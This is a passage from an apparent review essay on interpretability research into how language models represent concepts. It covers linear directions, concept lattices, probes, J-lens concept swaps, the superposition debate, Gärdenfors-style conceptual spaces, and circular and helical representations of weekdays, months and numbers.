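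Unlike gender, which has two poles, the concept "animal" has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues gave each concept a vector with a meaningful length as well as a direction. A category with several values becomes a shape with one corner for each value. If the model can raise the probability of each value separately, the shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. In a hierarchy, the step from "animal" to "bird" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", because becoming a bird should not make something more or less of an animal. They tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories, and found the expected pattern in Gemma and Llama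 3 models.

The right angles are weaker evidence for a hierarchy than they look. Suppose "dog" and "cat" have vectors d and c, of equal length and at right angles, and we estimate "animal" as their average, (d + c)/2. The step from "animal" to "dog" is then (d − c)/2, and its dot product with the "animal" vector is zero, so the two are at right angles. The same holds for any nested groups of words with such vectors, including groups picked at random. Park and colleagues use a more careful estimate than a plain average, but a test of the hierarchy still has to show that real categories do better than arbitrary ones.

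Xiong builds a richer order out of attributes such as "can fly" and "can hunt". An object with vector v has attribute m if v · dₘ ≥ τₘ, where dₘ is the attribute's direction and τₘ is a threshold. The objects with a given attribute therefore lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap, so "bird of prey" is the overlap of "can fly" and "can hunt". Containment between regions orders the concepts into a lattice, in which any two concepts have a narrowest concept that covers both (their join) and a broadest one that falls under both (their meet).

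For five areas of WordNet, Xiong had GPT-4o write attributes and label which objects have them, then estimated a half-space (a direction and a threshold) for each attribute in three open models. The half-spaces recovered GPT-4o's labels with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 70 to 83 per cent, against 45 to 50 for random directions. Predictions of which concepts fall under which others scored 57 to 77 per cent, against 33 to 51. A simpler method based on averages did better than the half-spaces in one case, plants in the Mistral model.

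The evidence about the models is the lattice's agreement with WordNet, not its existence, because any table of objects and attributes yields a lattice, and applying thresholds to random vectors would produce such a table. That agreement is partial, and the meets are especially doubtful. The meet of "horse" and "zebra" should contain only animals that are both, but the top results were "horse", "pony" and "stallion".

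### What early probes found

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 did much to popularise the direction account. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2 models and fitted a linear regression from the activation at the last token of each name to the place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the regression explained about 91 per cent of the variation in places left out of the fitting. A similar regression explained about 84 per cent of the variation in the years in which historical figures died. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better, which suggests the information was already in linear form.

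When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the data used to fit their probes, the probes did worse. The probes still put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. Part of the original score therefore came from learning where each country's places are, the kind of memorising that a control task can reveal.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using simple sentences about cities, translations and numbers. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. A probe trained only on comparisons between numbers could tell true Spanish–English translations from false ones almost perfectly, so it can't have relied on the subject matter. Adding the truth direction to the activations also made the models treat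 false statements as true. Later work has shown that such a direction is less stable than these results suggest, and can even reverse during a conversation.

For relations, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single linear map could stand in for many layers of computation. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

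o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation for the subject, say Miles Davis, and o the one for the answer, "trumpet". They computed W from the model's Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly, and averaged it over a few examples. In GPT-J, the linear map gave the model's own answer in more than 60 per cent of cases for 48 per cent of the 47 relations. It failed almost completely on some of the others, such as the chief executives of companies. A company's activation gives little hint of its chief executive's name, so a model may have to retrieve each one separately, as the stored-fact account would predict.

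### Swapping one concept for another

Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the same kind of approximation to everything a model might go on to write. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change to the activation at some layer would affect the final activation at that position and all later ones. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, Jℓ, and multiplied it by U, the matrix that turns a final activation into token scores. The rows of UJℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "spider" at layer ℓ is the direction that, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to write "spider" now or later.

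To replace one concept with another, the researchers measured how much of each concept's J-lens vector the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. This left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. After "spider" was swapped for "ant", the model answered "6". On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this one, the swap produced the appropriate new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

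To test whether the vector for "ant" simply contains a little of "6", the researchers swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, so the model seems to have used the animal to work out the number of legs.

A single swap can also change several answers. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent when asked for those of France. The direction account predicts this, since changing a direction should affect any later layer that uses it. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed mostly where the original concept's vector had been only weakly present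 in the activation.

These experiments are better than the early probes because they intervene and because one vector affects many tasks, but they do not show that a whole activation is a sparse sum of concepts. At most about 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time, which fits the account, but together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. That small part still had a large influence. The researchers built a separate probe for each unspoken middle step and split each probe into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-lens part fixed.

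Some uses of knowledge bypass these vectors. When researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one, the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that can proceed without these vectors. The swap of France for China shows that changing a J-lens vector can be enough to change which capital the model recalls, but ordinary recall may use a different mechanism.

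### Directions without a fixed meaning

Hewitt's own experiments, from November 2026, challenge both of Olah's principles. He used gradient descent to find a single steering vector that makes a model do one of four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on how large a multiple of it he adds. If intensity were scaling, a larger multiple should have strengthened the same behaviour. He also found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task, which conflicts with composition as addition.

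One objection is that these vectors are artificial. Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with strange effects, and the model may never produce anything like them. He answers that averages of activations and autoencoder features are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent often steer better. He challenges anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples. His more modest conclusion, that the later layers can respond to a direction in quite different ways at different strengths, doesn't depend on such a definition. He also allows that some directions may be linear, so his results count more against a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature is linear, than against a weak one. They don't undermine the France–China swap, but they make it risky to assume that a direction that worked at one strength will mean the same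 at another.

### Was superposition the right diagnosis?

The case for sparse autoencoders rested on the belief that neurons are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence for that belief. The most famous example was a neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

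Another example is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. When he made the network smaller, each neuron covered a broader concept, such as all cars instead of one kind, rather than combining unrelated ones.

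He attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's original function broadens during training. His example is a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related ones. He acknowledges that these figures depend on how one counts weak activations and what one treats as a single thing.

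His colleagues supplied more systematic evidence in November. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are strongly positive (above the 97th percentile) or strongly negative (below the 3rd). When they switched a neuron off and put back activations simulated from its written description, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, at least for strong activations. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026).

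The essay quickly drew replies. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results were based on and whether the descriptions would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are fair questions to ask about any interpretability method, including autoencoders.

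A more technical objection is that Tigges and colleagues left the shared MLP block untouched in the model they tested. That model sends each token through a few blocks selected for it, as well as through one block shared by all tokens. When inneratom-ai counted the shared block too, the proportion of neurons the model kept rose from about 8 to 18 per cent, though ranking the neurons differently lowered it to 12. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted into blocks.

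Cammarata's case is strongest for neurons, and it is easy to overgeneralize. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts that trained transformers use superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream has much more need to save space. Model sizes support the second reason. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, each adding its own fixed vector to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one job, those vectors could not all be at right angles.

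Anthropic's researchers still treat superposition as real. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies one of its expected side effects. Because components communicate through a stream with too few dimensions, two unrelated components can end up strongly connected in a way that is useless or even harmful to the model. Such connections would make the weights hard to read even if every neuron and feature had a clear meaning.

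For the direction account, the dispute is mostly about whether to get the directions from neurons or from autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to interpret the fixed vector that each neuron adds, so they treat the neuron as the source of a direction. If most neurons are as easy to interpret as Cammarata believes, researchers may no longer need an autoencoder to find concepts, but those concepts would still reach later layers as directions in a crowded space.

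### How far apart are two concepts?

If a model represented Monday, Tuesday and Osaka as vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, every pair would be √2 apart, so Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Osaka. The model's knowledge that Tuesday follows Monday would have to be stored elsewhere, for example in weights that map the Monday direction to the Tuesday direction.

Activations can still be closer or further apart, because they share concepts. With concept vectors exactly at right angles, the squared distance between two activations is

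|h − h′|² = (a₁ − a′₁)² + … + (aₙ − a′ₙ)²

Paris and Lyon might both contain "city" and "France" and differ in "capital", which would put them closer together than Paris and Osaka. The latitude and longitude directions that Gurnee and Tegmark found add a rough map. But the account does not explain which concepts Monday and Tuesday should share that Monday and Thursday do not, or why the week should loop from Sunday back to Monday. Park's simplex has a corner for each kind of animal, but the theory does not fix the lengths of its edges, so mammals could be as close to fish as to birds. Xiong's lattice orders concepts by inclusion, which doesn't help with the days of the week because none of them includes another.

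Real concept vectors are not all at right angles. In Xiong's data, the directions for "eat grasses" and "eat plants" lie close together, as do those for swimming in water and living in the sea. Such overlaps can be seen as interference caused by limited space or as part of the model's knowledge of the concepts. A larger model should reduce the overlaps if they are interference, but keep them if they are knowledge. In the latter case, an autoencoder that gives each day of the week a separate feature would break up the ring the days form and lose their order.

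## Knowledge as a space of concepts

The concept-space account starts from distance, which the direction account leaves largely unspecified. It comes from a theory of human concepts that the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors set out in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), drawing on the American psychologist Roger Shepard's work on similarity.

### Colour as a conceptual space

Gärdenfors describes an object by its position along "quality dimensions" such as temperature, weight or hue. Dimensions that always occur together form a domain. Colour is a domain with three dimensions. Hue runs round a circle from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Saturation is the distance from the grey centre of the circle, and lightness runs at right angles to both.

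The more alike two colours look, the closer together they lie in colour space. In 1962 Shepard showed that a computer program could recover the colour circle from people's ratings of how similar pairs of colours looked. In 1987 he proposed a law for how similarity depends on distance. If someone learns a response to one stimulus, the probability of the same response to another falls roughly as e^(−kd), where d is the distance between the two and k is a constant. With k = 1, it falls to 37 per cent at distance 1, 14 per cent at distance 2 and 5 per cent at distance 3. If a model's knowledge is deformable, the side effects of an edit should fall off with distance in a similar way.

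Distances also settle where one colour ends and the next begins. Each colour has a prototype, its most typical example, which a learner could estimate by averaging examples. A new colour x counts as red if it lies closer to the prototype of red than to any other. The boundary between two prototypes p and q is where the distances are equal:

|x − p|² = |x − q|², which simplifies to 2x · (q − p) = |q|² − |p|²

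The squares of x cancel, so the boundary is flat. If the prototypes for red and yellow are equally saturated and have hues of 0° and 60°, the boundary between them falls at 30°. If the language gains a word for orange, with its prototype at 30°, boundaries at 15° and 45° replace the old one, and the regions for red and yellow shrink. The prototypes determine the boundaries, so the boundaries don't have to be stored separately.

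Regions with flat boundaries like these are convex, which means that a region containing two points also contains every point between them. Point b lies between a and c when the distances satisfy d(a, b) + d(b, c) = d(a, c). Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties are convex regions of a single domain, so no everyday word should cover red and yellow but leave out the orange between them. A richer concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, including colour, taste and shape.

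The theory works best for things people can perceive. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026) applies the theory to chess strategies and notes that dimensions for abstract concepts are hard to choose.

### Circles, a helix and a counting curve

The best-known shapes in language models are the circles of weekdays and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that do not break down into simpler ones. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or if they are never active together. A circle meets neither condition, because one coordinate nearly fixes the other.

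To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They expected an autoencoder to cover a circle with many overlapping features, so they grouped features that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Some of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 represented weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. An autoencoder can therefore split a ring into many features, but researchers can recover the ring by grouping features with similar directions.

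Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a probe that maps the activation at "Monday" to a point on a circle, moved that point to another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost as much effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, so having the circles is not enough for a model to do the calculation.

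For numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a helix in three mid-sized models. It represents a number x by x itself and by its position on several circles:

cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" fits a helix to the models' activations, confirms it by patching, and concludes that the models add by the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. The helix's circle with period T = 10 records the last digit, since 7, 17 and 27 all fall at the same point. On this circle, 7 lies at 252° and 5 at 180°. The sum is 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

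Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied the same three models doing addition and multiplication, and tested whether each shape belonged to the quantity being studied or to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the final 1, so a circle for the last digit of the answer might come from the model's representation of 21. They removed related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. In 81 per cent of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not increase, and they classified it as inherited. Only 46 cases passed all their tests for decodability, shape, ownership and effect on the output. These tests are strict, since a quantity represented as the sum of its parts counts as inherited by definition. Inherited shapes also affected the output about as often as the others.

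A circle that carries information may not be where the calculation happens. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B does month arithmetic with the number circles, whose periods are 2, 5 and 10, instead of a circle with period 12. Perhaps the calendar circle identifies the month in the question, and later layers then treat June as 6. That would fit both this finding and the patching results in the earlier models.

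Some shapes represent quantities that appear nowhere in the text. In text with lines of fixed width, a model has to predict line breaks even though it receives tokens rather than letters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The paper found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve. Families of sparse features divide this curve into stretches, much as place cells in an animal's brain divide up a room. Attention heads twist the curve to estimate how much space is left, and later steps arrange the estimates so that a flat boundary separates cases where the line should break from cases where it should continue. The researchers tested this account with interventions and also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count.

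A picture of a circle can mislead, because a researcher chooses which dimensions to plot. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, let several shapes compete. For each one, they wrote down the distances d it predicts, found the linear projection W of the activations that best matched them, and measured the remaining error on new examples:

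stress = Σ (|Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A circle fitted calendar dates best in all three main models, though a different shape could fit better when the models answer other questions about the same dates. Adding noise to the dimensions that contained the shape made the models' answers worse, while the same noise in other dimensions had almost no effect. The stress scores for different shapes were often close, so a good fit for a circle does not rule out a semicircle unless someone has tested both.

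### Why the shapes arise

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a concept as a set of values with distances between them. If each value has its own representation, and a small change in value makes only a small change in representation, then under a mild technical condition the representations must have the same topology as the concept. A range of years becomes an unbroken curve that may bend and stretch but can't cross itself, and a cycle of hues becomes a loop.

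Matching distances needs a further assumption, that for nearby values the cosine similarity of two representations is a smooth decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between the representations is then

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

Each small step along the curve is therefore proportional in length to the matching step in the concept. These steps add up, so the length of the curve between any two points is proportional to the distance between the concept values they represent.

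Modell and colleagues tested both assumptions. In one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, the names of colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were too far apart to fit an evenly spaced scale. The researchers then measured distances between years using the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. These distances had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are almost five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. But the researchers chose it after the even scale had failed, and for the text embeddings they had to discard most of the dimensions before the distances matched. The evidence for order is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular spacing.

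This theory assumes an orderly relation between concept and representation, but doesn't explain why training should produce one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words occur together. They work mainly with months, but the same argument applies to weekdays:

1. For each pair of days i and j, compare how often the two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance. A convenient measure is M(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))].
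2. Suppose that M depends only on how many days apart i and j are, going the shorter way round the week. Let it be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for days one apart, 0.3 for two and 0.2 for three (invented numbers). Monday's row of the matrix is then 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, and Tuesday's is the same row shifted by one place.
3. A simple word-embedding model learns a vector for each word such that the dot product of two vectors approximates M. The question is therefore which arrangement of seven vectors has these dot products.
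4. A matrix whose rows are shifted copies of each other always splits into waves. The wave that goes round k times in a week has strength λₖ = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.2 cos(6πk/7)], which gives λ₁ = 1.25, λ₂ = 0.44 and λ₃ = 0.20. (The wave with k = 0 is the same for every day, so it doesn't distinguish between them.)
5. Apart from a constant factor, day number j has the coordinates √λ₁ cos(2πj/7), √λ₁ sin(2πj/7), √λ₂ cos(4πj/7), √λ₂ sin(4πj/7), and so on. The first two place the days evenly round a circle in calendar order.

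With these numbers, the circle accounts for 66 per cent of the variation among the days. The faster waves account for the rest and make the curve ripple out of the plane. If every day occurred equally often with each of the others, all three strengths would be the same and no circle would stand out. The days would then all be equally far apart, so the distances between them would not reflect their order.

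The second step is an assumption about language, and Karkada and colleagues found that it describes real text well for months and for historical years. When they deleted every direct association between two months from a matrix of Wikipedia word statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings). The order survives because many other words are seasonal, and these are enough to place the months. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" does the reverse.

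That result is hard to reconcile with a catalogue of facts about which month follows which, since such a catalogue would need the deleted entries. But the proof covers only simple word-embedding models. Large language models show similar shapes, though they also change a word's representation according to its context, which the theory does not explain. And if word statistics alone produce a circle, finding one is little evidence of what a model does with it.

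### Looking for human quality dimensions

Word statistics may be a poor guide to perception, because people seldom write down what everyone can see. For example, "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, nevertheless tried to recover perceptual dimensions such as sweetness from language models. They used a model's vector for "a very sweet food" as the direction of sweetness and scored each food by the dot product of its vector with that direction.

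This barely worked at first, because the vectors for general descriptions lay in a different part of the space from those for particular foods. The researchers therefore trained the model to bring the two together. They used 123 properties with examples written by GPT-4o, along with people's ratings of rocks, smells and music. Llama 3's average score for six tastes rose from 53.5 to 72.6 per cent, without training on the taste ratings. It did best on saltiness (79.1) and worst on bitterness (60.6).

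The model evidently contained information about taste that a little training could bring out. But this simple method could not read taste from the way the original model arranged foods and descriptions, so the result is weaker evidence that the model already had a human-like taste space. Each of these quality dimensions is also a direction, so the direction and concept-space accounts agree on this point.

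### Training a model towards a shape

If a shape helps a model to calculate, supplying it during training should help the model learn. Two studies from November 2026 tried this. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, trained small language models from scratch on web text with a little arithmetic mixed in. They added a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = text loss + λ[1 − CKA(H, F)]

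H contains the model's activations for a set of numbers, and F contains the points where those numbers would lie on an ideal helix. Like RSA, CKA is a similarity measure that compares the relations among items and ignores rotation, shifts and overall size. The extra term therefore specifies how numbers should be arranged relative to one another, but not the answer to any sum.

In models with 53 million parameters, the helix raised accuracy on new addition problems, averaged over all of training, from 18 to 70 per cent. A shuffled helix, with the same points assigned to the wrong numbers, gave no improvement. The correct helix also helped in every larger model tested, up to 1.07 billion parameters.

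However, the benefit depended on the task. In another experiment, the helix improved addition and subtraction but made multiplication worse. The helix helped partly because these models read each number up to 999 as a single token, so they have to learn that 47 is four tens and seven units. Giving the model separate digits sped up learning about as much as the best target shape did.

Hong and colleagues also trained models towards six shapes at once, including a sphere for cities and a lattice for physical dimensions. Accuracy rose on all six tasks, by 46.9 percentage points for numbers and 5.8 for countries. In the five tasks other than numbers, the target positions already encoded the answers, so those gains show only that a model can use a structure it is given.

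Todd and colleagues corrected an existing model instead. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered only 36.3 per cent of questions such as "What month is four months after June?" when the number of months could be as high as 95. They trained it to place the starting month and the number of months more exactly on its number circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, compared with 71.9 for ordinary training on the answers. In a similar experiment with line breaks, training on the shape cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training cut it to 4.6.

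The researchers then copied the improved number circles into the original model, but its accuracy on months hardly changed (37.3 per cent). Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain. So the geometry is a good training signal for this task, but the better answers must also depend on something else that the training improved.

### Beyond short ordered lists

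The clearest cases all involve small domains with an obvious order, such as days of the week, months and numbers, and people already knew what shape each should have. Much of what a model knows has no such order. The fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, doesn't place Paris on any familiar scale. Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few interpretable features with more than one dimension. Hong and colleagues trained models towards shapes for 36 domains. Among the target shapes that did not contain the answers, only those for numbers and months gave robust gains. But many of the shapes were crude guesses, so the lack of robust gains in a domain doesn't show that it has no useful geometry.

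Defenders have answered with less obvious examples, such as emotion, which psychologists often describe by how pleasant and how intense a feeling is. Goodfire's *The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks* asked a model to rate six emotions after every sentence of a story, then fitted a two-dimensional space to the ratings. The arrangement of emotions in that space closely resembled one based on human judgements. This extends the idea to something with no fixed order, but six emotions are very few points. The comparison also relies on the model's stated ratings, which it could produce without arranging its activations in the same way.

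Unsupervised discovery answers the worry that researchers find only the shapes they look for. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a search that found a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the far end. A sparse autoencoder had split the curve among 23 features, whose descriptions, such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", gave little hint of a common theme. Nobody had set the search to look for rhyme, so this example answers the worry better than the emotions do, though rhyme is still a single ordered scale.

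Geography is a partial exception, with two dimensions and many more items. Karkada and colleagues found that the representations of 48 American states vary smoothly across the map, roughly as they would if word statistics depended only on distance. This supports the view that knowledge of places forms a space of concepts, but it doesn't show whether arbitrary facts with no natural layout can also form one.

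### Convex regions and curved manifolds

Gärdenfors's convex regions are different from the curved manifolds in language models. A region is the set of points that count as one concept, such as red, while a manifold is the set of points where the activations lie as a value such as hue changes. In the colour space, the point halfway between vivid red and vivid yellow is an orange with 87 per cent of their saturation, and the point halfway between two opposite hues is grey. The circle of vivid hues is therefore not convex, although the regions for red and orange are.

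A circle of the days of the week is more like one of Gärdenfors's quality dimensions than a concept. "Weekend" would be a region of the circle that includes Saturday and Sunday. This region is convex if distance is measured around the circle, because it is a short arc. But if distance is measured straight through activation space, a convex region would also have to include the straight line between the two days, which runs inside the circle, where the model's activations may never go. Finding a curve therefore does not confirm that concepts are convex, and anyone testing for convexity has to specify which distance they mean.

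It is also unclear whether anything lies between one weekday and the next on the circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same shifts but questions this interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3° round the circle, while neighbouring days were at least 44° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

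They also tested whether the model uses positions between days on the circle to represent time. Moving the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction off the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents time of day, but not along the circle. The positions between days did not represent uncertainty either. When a sentence could have meant either of two days, the activation moved inwards from one of them rather than around the circle towards the other.

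Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states for the days of the week, arranged in a circle. This is compatible with the theory of Modell and colleagues, which gives seven separate points for a concept with only seven values. The distances between the points still reflect the order of the week. Small changes to an activation affected later layers least when the activation was near one of the days, and these stable areas stretched inwards and outwards like spokes. Seven areas, each around a typical point, look more like Gärdenfors's regions around prototypes than like a continuous ring, although Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the areas are convex. Weekdays may also be unusually discrete, and the researchers leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

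## Whether models use straight lines or curves

A curve in a model's activations might be a by-product of word statistics, and the model might never use the curve. One way to test this is to push an activation off the curve and look at the output.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Tuesday and Friday are three steps apart, or about 154°, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is cos 77° ≈ 0.22 from the centre. The days nearest to that midpoint, Wednesday and Thursday, are each 0.81 away from it, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87).

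At that point, a model that stores separate facts should answer Tuesday or Friday, or fail to retrieve a day at all. If the direction account is right, the two days should share the probability. If the concept-space account is right, the output may make little sense, because ordinary text never puts the model in this state. On that account, the better route to Friday follows the circle.

A sudden jump from Tuesday to Friday would not show which of the last two accounts is right. Suppose later layers score each day by its dot product with the activation. If the days lie on a flat circle, Wednesday and Thursday score 0.20 at the midpoint of the straight line between Tuesday and Friday, while Tuesday and Friday score 0.05, so the days in between should come out slightly ahead. But the weekday curve derived earlier from word statistics ripples out of its plane. With the same invented numbers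 (1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2), Tuesday and Friday score 0.6 at the midpoint and the days between them score 0.45, so the answer jumps. Two better tests are whether the output near the middle makes sense and whether the curved route does any better.

### Steering round the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They reduced the activations in layer 28 to 64 dimensions, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages in order.

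They then fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words together. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and a little to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs form a ring as well. (The researchers took square roots of the probabilities first, which makes ordinary distance a good measure of how much two such lists differ.)

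Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the behaviour curve, while straight-line distances between the same activations matched less well. The table lists these correlations first, and each cell gives the figure for the curved or recovered path before the one for the straight line.

| Task | Correlation with distances in behaviour | Departure from normal outputs when steering | Fit of the recovered path to the curve (R²) |
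|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

To steer the model, the researchers replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day, month, letter or age. The second column of figures gives the outputs' distance from the behaviour curve, added up along the path. On average, this total was 2.8 times as large for straight lines as for curves.

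The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a sequence of outputs along the behaviour curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent much like the activation curve, though the match was less close when the outputs were ages.

The curved route succeeds partly by construction, because it passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, which should produce those answers. The straight line's failure and the reverse experiment are more informative, since neither result follows from how the researchers fitted the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast in a small video model that predicts how a car moves through a valley. When the activations followed the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly up the hill, but when they followed the straight line, it blurred partway and then jumped to its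 destination.

In all four language tasks, the answer is the concept itself, and layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model. The experiments therefore show that the curve matters for giving an answer, but not that the model uses it to work out the answer.

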